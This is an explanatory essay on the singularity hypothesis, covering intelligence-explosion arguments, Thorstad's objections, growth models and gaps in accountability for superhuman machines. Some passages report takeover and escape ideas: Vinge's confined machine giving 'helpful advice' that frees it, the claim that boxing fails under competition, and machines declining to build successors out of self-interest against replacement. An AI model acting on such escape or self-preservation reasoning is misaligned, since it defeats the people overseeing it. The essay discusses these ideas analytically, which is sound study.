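# The Singularity Hypothesis and the Autonomy and Accountability of Machines More Intelligent Than Humans

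## The claim that machine intelligence will surpass ours

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. The growth would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Defenders of the hypothesis expect this process to make machines far more capable than humans within a short time. They think the future of people would then depend mainly on what the machines do.

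Opinion is split on whether machine intelligence will surpass ours. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the claim is false, but counts among its defenders the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a sizable minority of AI researchers. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection with essays from both camps, note that critics who see the claim as a religious idea mock it as the "rapture of the nerds". People disagree partly because they have meant different things by the claim.

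### A machine that designs machines

The word "singularity" goes back to a remark that Stanislaw Ulam credited to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann. In his obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The wording is Ulam's summary, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own, and it concerns technology in general. Alan Turing spoke specifically about machines in a 1951 lecture, which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

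The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The argument then runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person could.
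3. Its designs would include machines better than itself, which could design better ones again.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition implies almost directly that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, but it does not imply an intelligence explosion. Such a machine might produce a successor only slightly better than itself, and each later gain might be smaller still, so that intelligence approaches a limit. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, or the generations to come faster. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen without stating this assumption, which Chalmers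 made an explicit premise in 2010.

Readers often pass over the proviso about docility. Kurzweil (2005) even quotes the passage in *The Singularity Is Near* but stops just before the proviso. This condition is demanding, because the machine has to be willing to help people control it, and people have to understand its advice well enough to apply it. It is also circular, since the method of control would come from the machine that needs controlling. A person much less able than the machine would struggle to tell sound advice from advice that merely looked sound.

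In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected the intelligence explosion to end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. The 1965 paper nonetheless opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but its failure does not refute the argument, which is conditional and does not predict when such a machine will be built.

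### Whether such a machine would be anyone's tool

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its worst consequence. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which our existing models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than us has begun to drive events.

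The argument is an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems roughly as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster than we do would surpass us somewhat as we surpass other animals. Vinge thought such a mind might come from AI, but also from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

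The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman systems with physical barriers or built-in rules and examining their results before using them. Vinge doubted that barriers would work. He compared the machine to a person confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" for the captors that would happen to set the prisoner free. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, and that competition between developers would favour the rival. He thought competition would defeat a ban too, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first.

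The rabbit comparison proves less than it seems to, because rabbits did not design humans or influence what humans would want, whereas engineers shape the aims of the machines they build, as Good urged in 1959. The point about competition seems stronger, because it requires no assumption about the machine's aims.

The argument assumes only that developers compete and that caution puts them at a disadvantage. Vinge also acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before any machine "woke up".

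### The argument from long-run trends

Kurzweil (2001) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing rather than from a machine that designs machines. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plots the computing speed that a thousand dollars bought across 49 machines, starting with the mechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. The doubling time of speed per dollar fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

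Kurzweil attributes accelerating progress to feedback. Each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, and success attracts more money, which speeds up progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it; integrated circuits were the fifth such method in computing. Kurzweil extended this pattern to technology as a whole and estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

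In Kurzweil's account, growth rates stay finite, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. He expects most people to enhance theirs by merging with their technology until human and machine can no longer be distinguished. Loss of control therefore alarms him less than it alarms Vinge, but he still expects it. He writes that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that we are wrong to believe we could switch the technology off.

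The weak point in the argument is the step from computing power to intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2045 date as an extrapolation of hardware trends plus a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. For the software, Kurzweil relied on brain scanning, which he expected to yield working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Today's leading AI systems came instead from training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data. In an interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil told the American radio programme Science Friday that his 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 no longer sounds strange to anyone. He may still turn out to be right about the timing, but that would not show that his reasoning was correct.

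### The hypothesis in three parts

Eden and colleagues found acceleration and discontinuity in every account of the singularity they surveyed. Thorstad builds on their work to give the hypothesis three parts: a quantity that grows, growth that accelerates, and a break in human history caused by that growth.

This claim is about the general intelligence of AI systems. Good also focused on intelligence, while Kurzweil focused on something closer to the power of technology as a whole. Intelligence is harder to measure than technological power, and a scale made for people, such as IQ, may be meaningless for a mind far outside the human range.

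The singularity hypothesis calls for acceleration that is both strong and sustained. Thorstad points out that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. Most versions of the hypothesis require faster growth. Many things also grow explosively for a while and then stop. A 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but a 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

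Any threshold for how far machines must surpass human intelligence to count as a singularity is arbitrary. Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Others accept a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the claims about how their intelligence would grow.

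Four terms name different points along this path, and writers often swap them.

- Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual work that a person can. An example would be a system that a firm could put into any desk job, and that would learn the job as quickly as a capable recruit.
- Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 does not qualify, since it could only play chess. A system that surpassed the best mathematicians, lawyers and generals, each at their own work, would.
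- An intelligence explosion is the accelerating growth itself, which squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Suppose that an AI system takes a year to build a successor twice as capable, the successor takes six months to do the same, and the next takes three.
- The singularity is the break in history that such growth would cause. Parliaments might still meet and vote, for example, while the course of events depended on what machines had decided.

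Each can occur without the one that follows it. For example, an explosion inside a laboratory could level off before it changed much outside. Some authors also use a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against recent critics, requires only rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, which they now do.

### Why the hypothesis strains ordinary accountability

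Good's proviso and Vinge's comparison with rabbits both concern who directs the machines. Who is accountable for what the machines do is a separate question, and discussing it requires some care with everyday words.

Autonomy comes in two kinds. A system has operational autonomy if it acts for a period without step-by-step human direction or approval, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. It has goal autonomy if it chooses or revises its own ends, not only the means to ends that others set. Control is the ability to know what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. People can keep control of a machine that has a great deal of operational autonomy.

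Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, which most philosophers think requires knowledge and control. Accountability means having to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can exist without moral blame.

Suppose a bridge collapses. The engineer who signed the drawings knew the loads and could have refused to sign, so may deserve blame. An inquiry can demand an explanation and end the engineer's career if it is poor. The construction company may owe damages even if nobody was careless. These ways of holding people accountable work well because somebody understood the design and could have stopped it from being built.

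If a machine far more able than any engineer designs the bridge, it may use principles that no engineer can follow. Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The engineer can still sign the design, but the signature no longer shows that the engineer understands it. Acceleration makes this worse, because a new design may arrive before anyone has finished checking the last one. The engineer could refuse to sign, but without being able to give reasons, and refusing will be expensive for a firm whose rivals accept the designs.

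People already answer for things they neither understood nor directly controlled. Employers pay for the mistakes of their staff, and ministers resign over the failures of their departments. But these arrangements depend on someone lower down who did understand, and who can be questioned, retrained or dismissed. If no such person exists, there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine's act calls for someone to be responsible but nobody fittingly is. Victims cannot simply sue the machine either, because AI systems, unlike companies, lack legal personality, the status of holding rights and duties in law.

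## The philosophical argument for the claim, and the objections to it

The urgency of these accountability problems depends on how far and how quickly machine intelligence will grow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument for such growth into separate premises, so that a sceptic has to say which one fails.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers calls a system at least as intelligent as an average human "AI", one more intelligent than any human "AI+", and one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse "AI++". The argument runs:

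1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once it does, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt research. The definition is deliberately narrow because the argument would be trivially true if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

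In the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to matter, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and human culture keeps developing. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) answered that three centuries at that pace would add 90 points, which might reach AI+ but not AI++.

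Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second argument is weaker. Any creature that asks how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved in its own case, however rare it is in the universe, so our existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pressed this objection, and Chalmers accepted enough of it to give the argument from evolution a secondary role.

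Other critics deny that a machine could be intelligent at all. The philosopher John Searle holds that a machine could behave just like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, because a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood them. Thorstad is willing to accept something close to the first premise, and few recent disputes are about it.

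The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods are hard to extend to greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody has produced geniuses by improving the process, and making a brain simulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is easier to extend, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Laboratories build today's leading systems this way, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

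To reject the second premise, a sceptic would have to hold that human intelligence is the highest possible, or that our ability to build intelligence runs out exactly at our own level. Chalmers thinks either would be a strange coincidence. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued for a limit of this kind, claiming that ordinary computers can never build a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class, so a machine could be much more intelligent than humans without belonging to a higher one. This reply is enough to defend the premise against Bringsjord's objection.

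### The proportionality thesis

The third premise relies on Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creators, and that each system can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If AI++ means a hundred times the human level, 49 generations would be enough. The process must therefore continue for a while, though Chalmers points out that it need not continue forever.

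The argument that each generation of machines will design a more intelligent one depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always yields at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the series can stall. For example, a 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on, and no generation would ever rise more than about 21 percent above the starting point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each system to beat its creator by some fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such successors can exist.

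Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that, among humans, small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. Alan Turing's ability helped produce the computer, for example, while an average person's would have produced nothing important. So a 10 percent gain in ability might well lead to a gain of much more than 10 percent in the next generation.

Thorstad objects to this example on two grounds. First, it is local. It covers only the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and a thesis about dozens of generations needs evidence from more than one. Second, it confuses intelligence with design skill. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Restating the thesis in terms of design skill does not fix the example, because Turing's machines may have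 had no design skill at all, and the gap between Turing and an average person was not small.

Both charges succeed in removing the evidence for the proportionality thesis, though they do not show that it is false. Chalmers never claimed to have proved it. In his 2012 reply, he called it the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

The same reply includes a parody that came up in a discussion at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but nobody expects such an explosion. A defender of Good can answer that no teacher can enlarge the capacity of a pupil's brain, whereas a designer of machines can change the machine. This answer seems partly right, but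 it makes the argument depend on facts about machines rather than on its form.

Chalmers argues that something near the third premise might still hold even if the proportionality thesis fails. A system only slightly more intelligent than us could be far faster and exist in far more copies. Such a system might do in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog, reports a similar view from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to quicker, but was sure that there was a lot of room for improvement overall.

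### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles lie in the process itself, such as a ceiling on intelligence or diminishing returns. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows explosively has little connection to the abilities people care about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave the capacity intact but unused.

Some defeaters are situational, such as a global war or a shortage of resources. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or a similar resource. Chalmers expects the energy supply to last for many generations of AI+, but he doesn't give the figures needed to support this. Other defeaters are motivational. People might lose the wish to build such machines, or ban them. The machines might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that being replaced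 was not in their interest.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. A defender might reply that one AI+ with a strong desire to create greater machines is enough. Chalmers agrees if that system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to block it. The argument therefore predicts what intelligent systems will be able to do, but leaves open what people and machines will choose. Vinge's claim that competition defeats every ban concerns whether defeaters will occur, so someone could accept all three of Chalmers's premises and still reject it.

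### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the matter as a ratio, which Thorstad examines at length:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is therefore true almost by definition, much as speed is distance divided by time. It is useful because it lets us ask separately how optimization power and recalcitrance will change. Optimization power should rise once a machine does much of its own design work, because the machine's effort improves as it becomes more intelligent. An intelligence explosion requires recalcitrance to stay low for a sustained period while this happens.

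Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance:

- If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, quick improvements may follow, such as simplifying the simulation or copying the brains of several people.
- A system can gain a great deal by absorbing more content, for example the whole Library of Congress.
- Engineers can run an existing system on more or faster hardware.
- A single clever insight about software might be the only thing missing.
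- A system that has relied on narrow techniques might reach the point where its general reasoning takes over, and then turn that reasoning on its own design.

Thorstad finds the first three reasons plausible but too modest. They describe gains that come with any new technology, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain simulation may soon slow down. On content, Thorstad remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. That seems unfair, since no one has read more than a small fraction of it. Thorstad thinks the last two reasons merely restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. He is right about this, because both describe how an explosion could happen and neither makes one likely.

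Bostrom also argues from history. He supposes that a system's capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant, which he thought broadly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. Recalcitrance would then have been falling in inverse proportion to capacity. If a machine's own effort also rose with its intelligence, growth would be faster than exponential. However, effort did not stay constant, and the size of this error affects his conclusion.

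### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

The first reason concerns the burden of proof. Bostrom held that the transition to superintelligence would very probably take between minutes and a few years. Thorstad thinks such rapid growth is so unlike anything familiar that the claim starts with a low probability. Only strong evidence could raise that probability much, and showing that an explosion is possible would not be enough.

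One reply to Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper was that world economic growth has accelerated over the long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Thorstad answered this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of another summary, Harris (2024), *Summary*. He said that history shows jumps from slower to faster steady growth, and that no period of sustained growth has been faster than exponential. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that this amounted to admitting that growth had accelerated.

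Another commenter asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, would satisfy Thorstad. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are an obvious candidate, and much of the later dispute has been about them. The burden-of-proof argument does not challenge any particular premise, but it means that the proportionality thesis cannot be accepted without support.

The second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Research productivity in chips, the closest case to AI, fell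 eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the machines would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

Diminishing returns slow an explosion but do not by themselves prevent one. Suppose that each doubling of capability takes one and a half times as much research effort as the last, and also doubles the effort that machines can supply. Each doubling then takes three quarters of the time of the last, and growth accelerates. If each doubling instead took three times as much effort as the last, growth would slow. In the forum discussion, Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI noted that standard economic models with strong diminishing returns still predict runaway growth once AI can do most useful work and output can buy more AI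 workers. Thorstad, who had offered diminishing returns as one of five reasons, agreed that they were not decisive.

The figure for chips helps the defender a little. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold rise in the effort per doubling means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per *unit*, and later doublings contain vastly more units, so in hardware it fell steeply, though less steeply than he assumed. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains rose, which is true only of effort per doubling. His other correction, that transistor counts are not intelligence, is a stronger objection, because a fall in the effort needed to add transistors is little evidence of a fall in the effort needed to increase intelligence.

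Evidence about AI itself is harder to interpret. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems, which shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence on returns to software research as mixed, with returns plausibly high enough for runaway growth.

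The calculation also assumes that doubling capability doubles useful research effort. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, makes a similar assumption, that research labour rises in step with computing power. A critic objected that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would all share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a gifted engineer called Ava, whose copies could retrain and specialise, while a firm that kept hiring humans would have to settle for weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few copies would add useful effort, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Neither side had data, so the third premise still depends on the assumption that copies of a machine keep adding useful effort.

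The third reason is bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit how fast a whole process can run. If engineers make nine tenths of the work instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad doubts that every part of AI development will speed up together, since people still have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. One commenter on the forum replied that inputs can replace each other, so a laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. Another pointed out that bottlenecks had not kept machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go.

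The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. Substitution is the better reply, but it works only partly, because algorithms cannot replace all the electricity. Still, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Bottlenecks are mainly a problem for the literal version of the singularity, in which growth becomes infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time for each cycle of self-improvement to shrink towards zero, which is impossible if any step takes a fixed number of months.

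The fourth reason, physical limits, works in much the same way. The best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, tightly packed circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out endless growth, but sees little reason to think that the human brain is near the limit. So physical limits rule out an infinite singularity but leave AI++ possible. They matter more for the timing, since finding a way around one can take years.

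Fifth, Thorstad argues that performance grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than its inputs, then even exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

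Whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to offer a better measure that does grow exponentially. The odds of winning are a candidate, but nobody knows whether they track intelligence any better than the rating does. Neither side can infer the speed of an intelligence explosion from a test score without first saying what the score measures.

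### Whether intelligence is one measurable thing

Many critics begin by questioning the argument's assumptions about intelligence. Some hold that there are many mental abilities and no single quality that can be called intelligence. Others accept the idea for humans but doubt that it extends to machines. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections appear in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), notes that growth which looks exponential on one scale looks linear on another, and asks why the human level should be a special threshold. Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly match our ordinary sense of who is more intelligent than whom.

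The scale used to measure intelligence stops mattering if a singularity is defined as requiring enough growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a "strong singularity" as machine intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time, which would pass any threshold. But physical limits make infinite intelligence impossible, so no machine could meet this definition.

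Chalmers's own solution is to drop the word "intelligence". The argument requires only some ability, G, that is self-amplifying, meaning that people can build systems with more of G than they have, and that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If both conditions hold, G explodes and H rises with it.

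This answers the objection that intelligence is ill defined, since programming skill is much easier to test. It also answers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's worry that any measure humans devised would be hopelessly centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. Walsh's threshold, the human level, matters only if it is where G begins to amplify itself, and Chalmers allows that a less intelligent system might start the process.

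The argument still needs the proportionality thesis, now as a claim about G, and it also needs a second assumption, that increases in G lead to increases in H. Even if programming skill explodes, the ability to settle a political conflict might not. Chalmers finds the link more believable for science than for happiness. He adds that G need only improve the ability to *create* systems with H, which is a weaker requirement. The exchange seems most useful for replacing one vague question about intelligence with several testable questions about particular skills.

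### How much growth the claim needs

Several of these disputes depend on how large a change counts as a singularity. A commenter on Kruus's summary asked why the growth had to be "sustained". Thorstad again compared a short burst to the growth of world population, which was impressive but did not cause a fundamental break in history. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future, and that a few days of explosive growth might cause that.

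Defenders have moved towards smaller claims. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that its weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one, has better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but holds that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's five reasons are strongest against growth of a thousandfold or more, and much weaker against a few years of unusually rapid progress.

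In the 2024 forum discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on risks from AI, suggested economic growth of more than tenfold within a decade as an intermediate test. He thought such growth was compatible with humans remaining "easily and robustly in control". Riley Harris, who wrote the summary under discussion, drew a similar line between AI that can do most useful work and AI that could overpower everyone who resisted it. Economic models of automation support claims about the first kind, but getting from there to the second takes a further argument about what goals such machines would have and whether people could still stop them.

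## How fast self-improvement could run

An intelligence explosion requires each gain in capability to make the next one come sooner. One short equation covers both the cases in which that happens and those in which it does not:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here A is an AI system's capability, k sets the pace, and the exponent p determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. Doubling A doubles the rate of improvement when p = 1, quadruples it when p = 2, and multiplies it by about 1.4 when p = 0.5.

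Let A start at 1 and let k be 1 per year. The three exponents then lead to very different futures.

| p | A after t years | Length of the first three doublings (years) | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | infinite after one year |

To double, a system at level A has to gain a further A. It improves at a rate proportional to A^p, so doubling takes a time proportional to A ÷ A^p, which is A^(1 − p). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last: 1.4 times as long at p = 0.5, the same time at p = 1, and half as long at p = 2. At p = 2, the doublings take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to one year. Capability reaches 2 after six months, 10 after 0.9 years and infinity after one year, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

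Any p above 1 leads to a singularity. At p = 1.1 it arrives after ten years, but the curve is hard to tell from an exponential at first. After one year A is 2.9, compared with 2.7 at p = 1. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers who use the equation expect it to fit for a while and then fail, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs out.

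### Jones's model with machines as the researchers

To work out p, economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes how research output changes when more researchers work at once. Jones expected it to be at most 1, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones thought that technology had nonetheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow.

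AI shortens this route, because better software supplies more researchers directly. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the computing power available. If machines do all the research, then L = C × A, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1 + λ − β)

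If the stock of chips stays fixed, the part in brackets is constant and the equation reduces to the first one, with p = 1 + λ − β.

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Many researchers express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, progress after full automation fades if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.386 and p = 1.39, so each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the one before. If β were 2 instead, r would be 0.7 and p would be 0.4, and each doubling would take one and a half times as long as the one before.

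The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent that this report calls p. If r is the ratio, then p = 1 + β × (r − 1), so the ratio and the exponent always fall on the same side of 1 and are equal when β is 1. Because β is close to 1 in the example above, the confusion is easy to miss there. With β = 0.5, however, a ratio of 1.9 would mean an exponent of only 1.45, and a much slower acceleration.

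### Doublings that halve in length

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gives an early example of growth towards a singularity. In Ord's simplified version, AIs doing the research double computing speed in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

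This is the p = 2 case. In Jones's terms it needs λ = 1 and β = 0, so that ideas never get harder to find, which is unrealistic given Thorstad's figures for the chip industry. But even if each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, as in an example from the previous section, the doubling times still add up to a finite total of eight years.

Solomonoff instead assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and expected this to speed up as machines joined the community of computer scientists. The date of the singularity then depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the singularity came after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it came after 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold thus made the wait less than five times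 as long, because most of the growth in computing power came from falling prices.

Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations stop being valid near that point, and predicted instead that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. In an afterword, he suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would produce much more than n times the science, since its parts could share everything they know. That would put λ above 1, as in Li and colleagues' example. His suggestion is the opposite of the "groupthink factory" objection, but he had no more data to support it than the critic had for the objection.

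### Improvement that comes in steps

All these equations model improvement as continuous, with every small gain feeding back immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

A singularity can't happen if every step takes at least some fixed minimum time. Only finitely many steps then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

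Ord proves that growth in steps produces a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without bound as the steps go on. Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth generation, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. Yet there is no singularity, since capability is finite on every date. This is because the total time in years, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit. The third and fourth terms together exceed one half, as do the next four, the eight after that, and so on.

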